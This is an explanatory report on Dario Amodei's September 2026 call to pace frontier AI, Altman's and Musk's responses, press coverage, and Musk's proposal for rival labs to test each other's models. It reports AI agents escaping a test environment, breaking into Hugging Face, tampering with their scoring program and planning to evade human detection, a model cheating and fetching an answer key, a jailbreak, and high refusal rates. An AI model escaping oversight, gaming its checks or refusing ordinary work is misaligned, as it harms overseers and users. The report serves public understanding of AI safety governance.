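# Elon Musk's support for slowing frontier AI in September 2026

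## What did Dario Amodei propose, and what did Sam Altman agree to?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the whole AI industry to improve its most capable models more slowly. Two competitors publicly backed him the same day. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he agreed and promised that his company would copy one of Amodei's measures. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right". Press reports soon described all three men as supporting a slowdown; Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, wrote that three chief executives were calling for a global one. Musk's three-word post added little to Amodei's proposal, so whether these reports describe his position fairly depends on what Amodei had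 proposed.

Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models and chatbot, in 2023. xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, so the coverage uses different company names for the same AI business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls Musk the chief executive of SpaceX, while Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, calls him the founder and chief executive of X.AI Corp.

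### Pacing and a pause

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and all three companies build them. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean improving frontier models more slowly, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. A pause is a halt in training models above some level of capability, for a stated time or until some condition is met.

Suppose a company finishes a model in January and plans to train a stronger one in February. If a six-month pause begins on 1 February, the company trains nothing above the agreed level until August, even if its safety staff finish their work in March. If the company is pacing, it keeps training and experimenting but delays the next big increase in capability until its staff have studied and secured the January model and outsiders have confirmed this. That might take three weeks or most of a year. A pause has a fixed length regardless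 of how the safety work is going, which makes it fairly easy to check, whereas outsiders may have trouble telling whether a company is pacing at all because the delay depends on circumstances.

Amodei said explicitly that he did not want to halt training or technical progress. He held to this in his follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He added that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that anyone could build AI safely. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei about how to slow AI and wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Lifland thinks that making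 the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

The word "pace" was already in use in July 2026, when employees of the leading Western AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, counted about 1,337 signatories. Amodei signed, and Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted the tools to be ready in case a slowdown was needed, and by September Amodei thought it was.

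### Amodei's two reasons

Proposals to pause or slow AI go back to 2023, when Musk signed an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute. Amodei wrote that the proposals made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world on their own and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that studying them for those dangers felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind after two developments.

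One of Amodei's concerns was speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it had become better at building the next generation of AI. In this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, models help build their successors, which then do more of the work and do it better, so each round can take less time than the last. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) cites a figure that Anthropic published in June, eight times as much code per quarter. That figure measures the company's code output and does not show that its models were improving eight times as fast. Amodei's claim concerns the direction of change rather than an exact rate. He feared that the process, if unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results, and he wrote that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

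The other was the incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction, had left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. According to Vonk, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had never intended, and that 700 of the agents had joined the attack to try to tamper with the program that scored their work. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models for months while they had access to such a board, and that it found out only after the break-in.

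The damage was small and no one was hurt, which Amodei thought made the incident too easy to dismiss. He argued that the same behaviour could become catastrophic if a group of agents were more capable but just as misaligned as the one in July, meaning that its behaviour departed just as far from what its developers want. He worried that within six to twelve months a group like this could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The timeline is his own judgement about a trend, and a reader who doubts the first reason will doubt it too, but his point about capability does not depend on it.

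Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the July incident had been its own. An Anthropic study he linked to gives this some support. According to Vonk's summary, researchers trained a large model on 80 real training environments with known loopholes, and by the end 40 per cent of the model's attempts involved some form of cheating. In simulated tests, the model also broke out of its test environment to get an answer key. Because the researchers chose faulty environments on purpose, the 40 per cent figure does not show how often ordinary models cheat. But faulty environments do get into training in practice, and Anthropic attributed its own incidents partly to imperfect filtering of them.

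Amodei argued that companies could use the extra time to study how training goes wrong, because researchers can learn much more about this from current models than from those of 2023. He emphasized interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, which he likened to a brain scan. He said researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens there, but estimated that a focused effort could greatly improve that understanding in one to two years. He hoped to delay critical levels of capability by about the same amount of time.

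Four days before the essay appeared, according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon explained in a series of widely read posts why he was leaving the company. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a post quoted in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety lead who remained at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Several reports presented the essay against this background. The resignation may have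 affected the essay's timing, but Amodei did not give it as one of his two reasons, and his signature on the July letter shows that he was moving in this direction well before it.

### The three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take in strict order. The steps differ a good deal in who would have to act, and only the first came with a promise.

**Embedded evaluators** are outside safety assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Amodei named METR as a possible example. The evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training that produces them. He pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and unilaterally,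 and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

According to Vonk, the terms include desks, access badges and company laptops for the evaluators, and a contractual right to publish what they find. Anthropic may black out material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but not findings because they are unfavourable. Amodei argued that a company's own reports are not enough because, although Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete. METR had a looser arrangement for its investigation at OpenAI, where its staff spent six days in August and OpenAI did not let them query the model that had led the attack.

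Vonk objects that Anthropic still chooses whom to invite, writes the contract and keeps the power to redact. Karpf goes further and asks whether the industry should police itself at all, noting that Anthropic was ahead in the race at the time and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The rule on redaction addresses part of the concern because it protects awkward findings, but it doesn't change who chooses the evaluators. A law could take that choice away from the companies, and Amodei did ask for a legal requirement.

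**Coordination among democracies.** In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". This is the part of the plan that would slow the whole industry, but the companies would face legal risk if they did it by themselves. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, and an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to release stronger models less often could appear to break that rule, whatever its motive. Amodei therefore asked for government support, in effect an antitrust waiver.

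*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways developers might stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities: voluntarily under public pressure, by collective agreement, under a single auditor who tests several companies' models, or because the law requires it. Its conclusion singles out antitrust law as an obstacle. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose their own way of structuring safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Their suspicion has some merit, because companies allowed to agree on safety could use the same meetings to agree on other things. That risk is relevant to how broad an exemption should be, but it remains unclear how rivals could lawfully agree on a speed without one.

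The third step is **global coordination**, in which the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China. They would start with measures in everyone's interest, and Nolan gives the example of a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. According to Vonk, the most far-reaching agreement would be a speed limit on AI that builds AI, which Amodei considered unlikely. Amodei also stressed how hard it would be to verify compliance.

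This step attracted the most criticism from people who otherwise liked the essay. Amodei wanted pacing to preserve the American lead in AI, and he described a Chinese lead as a grave danger. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, argues that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after such language. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei was asking a rival to join a scheme that he recommended at home partly because it would keep the rival behind. China might still agree to a ban on biological weapons work, since neither side gains from such weapons spreading, but it would be much harder to persuade China to accept a speed limit on AI development.

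Both later steps also needed the US government's cooperation, and in September there was little sign of it. President Trump had told reporters the week before that he was not worried about AI causing human extinction, according to *AI三大死敌罕见联手*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The article also cited a *Financial Times* report that substantial action before the November midterm elections was very unlikely.

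### Altman's reply

Altman replied on X the same day in a four-sentence post, which Reece (2026) reproduces in full in *Pacing the frontier*. He wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called the commitment to independent evaluators with "employee-like access" "a great idea" and added, "we will do the same." He ended by promising more news soon.

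Altman accepted pacing as a principle and committed OpenAI to the first step. Wheatley's paraphrase says the evaluators would have access similar to that of OpenAI's top employees, but Altman's wording does not specify the level of seniority. Altman named no evaluators and gave no starting date. His post does not mention common limits among companies, antitrust law or China, and his agreement that "we need to pace" does not specify how much slower OpenAI would go.

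There were other signs that Altman meant it. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that he told employees OpenAI was considering slowing its development of AI tools. The company had also postponed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen safeguards. Others agreed over the weekend. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among them, with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissenting. But the firm promises made on 12 September came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they concerned who may inspect the companies. Neither Amodei nor Altman had yet given a figure for the pace of development.

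## What did Elon Musk say, and what did he mean?

Musk replied to the essay with the words "Dario is right." Unlike Altman's four-sentence reply, his included no promise. He later tried to clarify the remark on X, and on 14 September he explained it at the All-In Summit, the Los Angeles conference of the technology podcast All-In. He told his interviewers he had meant that Amodei was right about how dangerous AI had become. By then, newspapers in several countries had reported that Musk wanted to slow AI down.

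### The post of 12 September

Musk reposted Amodei's essay on X and added his three words, according to *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). He must have done so by 12:36 p.m. New York time, when the Russian state news agency РИА Новости published a bulletin about it, *Илон Маск согласился с идеей главы Anthropic по замедлению разработки ИИ* (2026). The title means that Musk agreed with the Anthropic chief's idea of slowing AI development.

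It is less certain whether Musk or Altman posted first. In *'Dario is right'*, a Yahoo News report from the same day, Brewster (2026) wrote that Altman responded shortly after the essay appeared and that Musk followed. 澎湃新闻 mentions Musk before Altman but gives no times. Only Brewster describes a sequence, so that account deserves more weight. If it is correct, both replies were online by early afternoon in New York. In either order, Musk was agreeing with Dario's essay, because he named Dario and attached his words to the essay. The order would matter if he had been answering Altman, whose post endorsed both pacing and outside evaluators.

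Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had become dangerous in a new way, that companies were improving it too fast, and that they and their governments should take three particular steps. A reader could accept some of these claims without the others. But Amodei had put his recommendation in the title, so readers on 12 September had fair grounds to think that Musk agreed with pacing, though not that he had promised anything.

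### The interview at the All-In Summit

Chinese reports date the interview to 15 September, but it was still the 14th in Los Angeles. *Elon Musk & Gwynne Shotwell on AI Risks and Peer Review* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the American forum Free Republic, linked to All-In's English video at 11:06 p.m. Pacific time that day. *Elon Musk's bold AI safety idea* (The News International, 2026), a Pakistani newspaper's report on Musk's proposal, followed about three hours later. In the video, Musk joins partway through a conversation with Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX. He starts discussing the risks of AI at 27:37 and his proposed remedy a little over two minutes later.

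*马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, 李's article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, translates most of the interview into Chinese and is the fullest written record of it. One of the hosts reminded Musk of his post and asked whether he meant that Amodei was right about the harm AI might do or about the regulatory solution. Musk answered that he meant the danger, which was now very great and might grow exponentially as models developed unless safety work improved. He added that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI, not just Amodei, were calling their own models very dangerous, and he thought they deserved to be believed.

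In 李's Chinese version, Musk concedes before giving this answer that he had perhaps said more than he should have. He adds that he had tried to clarify the matter on X, but that the follow-up drew far less attention. The concession is poor evidence that he wanted to take the post back. It is an odd thing to say about a post of three words, and a translator could easily have turned regret at saying too little into regret at saying too much. On either reading, he went on to tell the host that he had meant the danger.

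Musk cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger and urged listeners to look up the details. He said that fanatical agents had worked away at the platform for a week and obtained administrator rights on OpenAI's servers, and that OpenAI had not noticed all week. He concluded that any sufficiently intelligent model seems to try to escape its restrictions. When the host asked how hacking could lead to everyone's death, Musk gave the example of an AI that gains control of military systems and launches a weapon. The host objected that those systems are not connected to the internet, and Musk replied that they presumably still receive occasional software updates.

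Much of this overlaps with Amodei's second reason for pacing, which he drew from the same incident. Both men described a gap between what models can do and how well people can keep them safe, but they disagreed about how to narrow it. Amodei wanted companies to slow the growth of capability so that safety work could catch up. Musk wanted better safety work, above all for rival companies to test each other's models before release, which he thought they could begin at once. He accepted that more regulation might become necessary over time and that Congress might eventually create a regulator. He did not ask anyone to build more slowly in this exchange, as 李 gives it.

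### The clarification on X

Neither 李's article nor 澎湃新闻's quotes the earlier post, which Musk said had drawn so little attention. 李's transcript includes only Musk's mention of it. 澎湃新闻 paraphrases a clarification in which Musk accepted Amodei's judgement that AI carries major safety risks, but not his whole programme of slowdown and regulation.

The paraphrase agrees with the interview on the main point, but its wording differs in saying only that Musk did not accept the programme wholesale. He could therefore have liked the idea of outside evaluators, for example, while rejecting a speed limit. The wording is weak evidence of this, because 澎湃新闻 published its article on 16 September, after the interview, and its journalists may have been paraphrasing what Musk said on stage rather than what he had posted before.

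The Shanghai article also seems to attribute his host's joke to Musk. It quotes Musk ridiculing AI companies for putting the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent while asking investors how many shares they would like. In the transcript, which labels each speaker, Musk says that people should believe the companies' staff, and the host then makes the joke about the shares. The article merges the two remarks into one quotation and takes its headline, about Musk accusing the AI giants of contradicting themselves, from the part that probably wasn't his. Its paraphrases of Musk therefore need some caution.

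Remarks Musk made before the essay better support his account. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez in Fortune on 23 July, reported that Musk had described his plan to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist. He wanted the leading companies to review each other's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. As an immediate measure, he suggested that they "at least just meet" every few weeks to discuss safety and security. So seven weeks before Amodei published, Musk was already worried about frontier models and had proposed a remedy other than slowing them down. That makes it less likely that he invented the distinction between danger and remedy in September to escape an awkward commitment.

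### How the press reported the post

The story appealed to editors partly because Amodei, Altman and Musk so rarely agree. In the South Korean business daily Financial News, 송 (2026) described Altman and Musk as constantly fighting each other but, for once, answering Amodei's appeal together. The article's headline, *아모데이·올트먼·머스크, 모처럼 의기 투합 "AI 개발 늦춰야"*, attributes the demand to slow AI development to all three.

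Most English-language reporters attributed slightly more to Musk than his post said. Murphy's phrase "global slowdown" was the broadest description, while Brewster wrote that three chief executives had announced their belief that the industry needed to slow down. These reporters were drawing inferences from Musk's agreement with an essay. Their inferences were reasonable on 12 September, but only Amodei and Altman had commented on the pace of AI development in their own words.

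A few reports used narrower wording that has proved more accurate. *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, said the two men agreed with Amodei's "assessment". The summary above *'Dario is right'* (Bates, 2026), published in the Irish Examiner on 14 September, said they supported his warning about the destructive power of AI, which is almost exactly what Musk said he had meant. But both reports had headlines about slowing AI down, and the headline is the part most people will have seen.

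The Korean reports contain a more serious error, because they credit Musk with agreeing to particular measures. 송 wrote that Altman and Musk had both agreed that independent evaluators should have access to all the frontier companies, as Amodei proposed. The article cites the Financial Times for the two men's support, but gives no separate source for the sentence about evaluators. The quotations that follow include Altman's promise about evaluators, but Musk is quoted only as saying that Dario is right. By using "they" for both men, 송 attributed Altman's commitment to Musk as well.

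이 (2026) wrote *AI 개발 너무 빠르다... 앤트로픽·오픈AI·구글 딥마인드까지 속도 조절 한목소리* for the Korean news site Insight. The article's summary uses *habui*, an agreement that parties reach with one another, to describe where the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX stood on the pace of AI development. The body uses *dongui*, which means assent, for Musk's remark that Amodei was right. The difference matters because an agreement among competitors about how fast to develop AI was the second step of Amodei's plan, the one that raised the antitrust problem, and nobody had reached one as of 12 September.

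The summit interview corrected some of this. On 15 September, International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) distinguished Musk's suggestion that rivals test one another's models from the other companies' call for a slowdown. Two days later, however, Grech's Substack essay *Dario Is Right* (2026) still described Musk as having signed on to Amodei's proposal along with Altman.

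### Embedded evaluators and a slower schedule

As far as is known, Musk did not accept embedded evaluators or a slower schedule for xAI or anyone else in September. His post mentions neither. In the interview he did agree with the principle behind the evaluators, that a company cannot evaluate itself, and this may be why the Korean claim looks plausible in hindsight. But he wanted competitors to do the evaluating, through access to a model before its release, so a company could adopt his arrangement without hosting any METR employees.

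Other leaders made brief statements that were clearer than Musk's. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that he agreed with Amodei's direction but that the details needed work, 이 reported. Altman had told his staff earlier that week that he could accept international coordination to slow AI development, according to 송. OpenAI's chief scientist had said that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed. Each of these statements concerns the direction or speed of development, so readers can compare it with what the speaker's company does afterwards, which they cannot do with Musk's three words.

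### Trump's rejection of a slowdown

Before Musk had explained himself on stage, reporters asked US President Donald Trump about the essay on Sunday 13 September at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, citing the Associated Press). He conceded that guardrails were possible, but complained that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. Stanciuc counted Musk among the people whose request Trump had dismissed, based on an Associated Press line saying that Musk had also agreed with Amodei.

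Trump hardened his position the next day. He called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech, and said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang on stage at the All-In Summit and told him that the fear of AI was a hoax. According to *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), Huang agreed, then praised an Anthropic whistleblower at the same event. These responses conflict less than they seem to, because Huang's view, as 澎湃新闻 summarises it, was that safety is first an engineering problem, and that companies should focus on building the technology safely instead of simply slowing the whole industry down.

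Musk gave his interview at the same conference and apparently on the same day. He does not seem to have answered Trump directly, and Trump's name does not come up in the exchange about AI that 李 translated. But his remarks contradicted Trump, who had called the fear of AI a hoax and a conspiracy. Musk said that the danger was very great, that the Hugging Face incident was serious, and that the companies' own staff were telling the truth about their models.

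Musk and Trump differed much less on the remedy. Musk's plan required no new law or agreement with China, and it didn't limit how fast an American company could go. Trump could have tolerated all of it. Musk didn't address slowing down while China continued, the subject on which Trump had been most emphatic.

Grech complained on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had defended their position since Trump attacked it. He was partly right about Musk, who had not defended a slowdown but had publicly defended the claim about danger three days earlier, in an interview Grech did not mention. By his own account, Musk had never meant to propose a slowdown, but someone who took the original post at face value would have noticed only that he wasn't defending one.

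### From the White House accord to December

On 29 September Musk joined Trump and a group of technology leaders in signing a voluntary AI safety accord at the White House, the closest he came to accepting part of Amodei's plan. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists him among the signatories, together with Amodei, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether the controls were effective, and to form a board committee to study the auditors' reports. The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

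Musk had now accepted some kind of outside scrutiny, since an external auditor examines a company's safety arrangements. The auditor's task is narrower than the one Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators, because it covers only the company's controls. The terms that Rugaber and colleagues describe would allow an auditor to work permanently inside the company with an employee's access, or to visit once a year and read documents. Musk's signature therefore did not commit him to what Altman promised on 12 September, although 송 attributed that commitment to both men.

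The accord had little force. At a session with reporters where Musk also spoke, Trump was asked whether it was binding and replied, "I think it's morally binding, yeah" (Roll Call, *Press Gaggle*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* described it as a set of voluntary safety standards. Trump planned a committee of about ten people to watch over the effort and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement.

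None of the steps that the Associated Press listed would slow anyone down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The terms suited the preference Musk had stated in July, for companies to police themselves with the government in reserve. But Musk's signature is not evidence that he opposed a slowdown. Amodei signed the same accord, told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was still under discussion, and continued to argue for pacing.

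Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, this time giving dates. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next Claude model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. ABC News reported the announcement the same day in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Gangwar (2026) adds in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones and wants other AI companies to follow its example.

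Musk made no widely reported reply in the first days of December. Less than a week of silence is weak evidence of his opinion, and he had already said in September which part of Amodei's argument he agreed with. But companies that wanted to pace frontier AI development now had a specific delay to match, which the first essay had not offered. There is no sign that Musk proposed matching it.

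## How would Musk's plan for rival companies to test each other's models work?

Musk wants the developer of each new frontier model to let its competitors test it for a week or two before release, which he calls peer review. He described the plan in an Economist interview published on 23 July 2026 and again at the All-In Summit on 14 September, but does not seem to have set it out in writing. He described the testing the same way both times but differed on what should happen when a developer ignores a warning, which largely determines how much the plan would constrain developers.

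### From early access to a public warning

A developer with a model nearly ready for release would give its rivals access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The rivals would never hold a copy of the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in July Musk thought a week or two of this access would be enough for competitors to "keep each other honest".

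Each rival then runs its own test harness on the model. According to *想要AI更安全 先让对手来"挑刺"* (2026), a report on the summit by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, Musk described a harness as a set of tests for whether a model will help someone build biological or nuclear weapons, or whether it deliberately deceives people. He said every AI company already has one. For example, if Google were about to release a new Gemini model, xAI might ask it thousands of questions about dangerous viruses, while Anthropic staged situations in which lying would help the model finish a task. Google would already have run similar but not identical tests.

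A rival that finds a problem tells the developer, who should then fix it. In a July interview, Musk said that the government should act only if a company had flagged a security problem and nobody was working to solve it. IT之家's *马斯克呼吁AI实验室携手审查安全问题* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of the same interview, adds that the companies would report potential risks to the authorities in Washington and Beijing. In September, Musk said that if a developer left a problem unsolved for too long, rivals could publicly declare the release unsafe. He expected the threat of legal liability to push the developer to act.

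A company that releases a model after a competitor has publicly warned it, with evidence, would struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen the harm. Its lawyers and insurers would know this and press for a delay. But the threat of liability works best for moderate harms, where victims can sue and the company can pay them. It would do little to deter the military disaster that Musk described at the summit, because no company could pay the damages.

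Musk gave the government a small role because he doubted that officials could judge a model. He told The Economist that someone without deep technical understanding, who "isn't driving the frontier of AI", would struggle to know whether a model should be released. But he did not reject regulation altogether. K-News' *Илон Маск предложил OpenAI, Anthropic, Google и Meta тестировать новые модели* (2026), a Kyrgyz report based on CNBC's coverage of the summit, reports that he said his system would not replace state regulation but that companies could introduce it sooner. In the July interview, he also endorsed a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a regulator that combines public and private elements, according to the summary accompanying the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

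Hassabis had made that proposal nine days earlier. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes it as a "Frontier AI Standards Body" that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. The body would test models before release. This would be voluntary at first, but its reviews could later become binding. Mutual testing would make sense as a stopgap until such a body existed. That would fit Musk's timetable, since he wanted his own system "immediately" and told the summit that nobody needed to convene the United Nations first.

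### The companies on the list

At the summit, Musk named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and "three or four" of the leading Chinese companies, which he did not identify. CNBC reported the list on 15 September. StartupCafe's *Elon Musk cere ca OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta şi marile companii chineze* (2026) relays that report in Romanian, and Aristegui Noticias' *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) relays it in Spanish.

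That makes eight or nine companies, so seven or eight rivals would test every new model. If nine companies each released one model, the group would have to do 72 evaluations (nine models with eight testers each). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released new models in the month before the July interview. At a similar rate, a company would nearly always have several rivals' models to test, each with a deadline of two weeks or less. The large companies could manage this, but their safety researchers would have to work on other companies' models, and the companies would be tempted to run only automated tests.

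Musk regarded China's participation as essential, and he told the summit that the United States should perhaps reach an agreement with China on peer review. According to StartupCafe, he thought China would probably agree. However, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* that experts considered a sweeping AI deal unlikely when Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met the following week. Companies could arrange mutual testing without such a deal, but a Chinese developer seems unlikely to give American competitors early access without its government's consent.

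There is a good technical reason to include the Chinese companies, which is that some of them publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and modify it. Axios notes that one of these open models, the Chinese Kimi K3, had reached frontier-level performance by the summer. A company that finds a fault in a closed model after release can restrict or withdraw it. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the weeks before release are the last chance to find a problem. However, the sanction is weaker in this case because liability in an American court would worry a developer in Beijing much less than one in San Francisco.

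No rival had agreed to the plan when StartupCafe published its report on 16 September, and none is known to have agreed since. The White House accord of 29 September provides for independent external auditors rather than competitors. Some companies may dislike the plan's premise that they cannot ensure safety on their own, as well as its details. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes some technology leaders as bristling at that suggestion.

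### The OpenAI and Anthropic tests of 2025

Two of the companies on Musk's list, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already tried something similar. On 27 August 2025 they published the results of a joint exercise in which each ran its internal safety and alignment tests on the other's models. According to 财联社, they gave each other API access and relaxed some external safeguards so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. 财联社 described it as the first time that leading AI companies had let a direct competitor run its internal tests on their models.

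In the exercise, Anthropic's researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Anthropic's Claude models to comply with simulated requests for dangerous help. OpenAI's researchers found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them somewhat less useful. Neither company seems to have used the results mainly to embarrass the other.

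The 2025 exercise shows that competitors can test each other competently when little is at stake, but it is only a partial precedent for Musk's plan. Two American companies took part voluntarily. They tested models that were already on sale, so no launch depended on the outcome and neither company learned anything about the other's unreleased products. Musk's version would add a deadline, a possible public accusation and six or seven more companies, some of them in a rival country.

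### Homework, varied tests and film ratings

Musk mainly argues that developers should not judge their own models. In 李's transcript of the summit interview, he says that you will always miss something, and he compares a developer to a writer who gradually stops seeing the mistakes in a manuscript. The evidence supports him on the need for outside testers. OpenAI had every reason to look for weaknesses in GPT-5.5's safeguards itself, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards on dangerous requests in general.

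But the institute is not a competitor, and its success counts against Musk's view that public officials lack the understanding to judge a model. The argument that companies shouldn't grade their own homework supports outside testing of some kind. The case for using rivals in particular also depends on their knowing more than anyone else about how frontier models fail, which is plausible, and on their reporting what they find honestly, which is less certain.

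In the same episode, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testers had confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly test the final configuration, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account. A rival with access for a week or two would face the same difficulty if the developer was still changing the model before launch. Musk's plan would need a rule that testers see the version the public will get, or that they can test the model again after any important change.

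His second argument concerns overfitting, which happens when a developer improves a model against a particular test until it learns to pass without becoming any safer, much as a student might pass by memorising last year's exam paper. If eight companies each bring different tests, a developer cannot prepare for all of them, and a model that does well is more likely to be safe in general. The argument is sound but limited, and it does favour several testers over one.

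Musk's plan works only while the tests stay secret, and two of its features would expose them. 李 reports that Musk also wants companies to release their safety testing tools as open source, which would help smaller developers but also let anyone train a model against the tests. The rivals would test through the developer's API, so the developer would have a record of every question they asked. It could use those questions to train its next model even without meaning to cheat, because it ought to fix the faults that testers find. The rivals would therefore have to keep writing new tests.

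A variety of testers also does little against a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested, since such a model may pass all eight companies' tests. Musk described a related problem at the summit, when he said the reasoning traces of the agents in the Hugging Face incident showed them planning how to avoid detection by humans. Different testers would help only if some were better at making a test look like ordinary use.

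Musk cited film ratings as evidence that an industry can regulate itself. He argued that American studios, under government pressure, had set up their own rating system, which reduced the need for officials to intervene, and said similar arrangements had worked well for video games. His account is broadly right. The film industry introduced its modern ratings in 1968, after decades of local censorship boards and a stricter code of its own, and the games industry created a ratings board in 1994 after US Senate hearings on violent games.

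Film ratings differ from mutual testing in an important way, though, because studios do not rate each other's films. A separate board employs parents to do it, and the games industry has its own board. Both systems look much more like Hassabis's standards body than Musk's peer review. They also rely on businesses other than the producers for enforcement, since many cinemas will not show an unrated film and large shops will not stock an unrated game. An AI company, by contrast, can release a model directly to its users. Cloud providers and app stores could perhaps refuse to carry untested models, but Musk did not suggest this.

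A film is also easier to review than an AI model. It is the same on every viewing, so a board that has watched it knows what is in it, and a mistaken rating does limited harm. A model gives different answers to different people, and when an agent program uses it, it can take actions that no tester tried.

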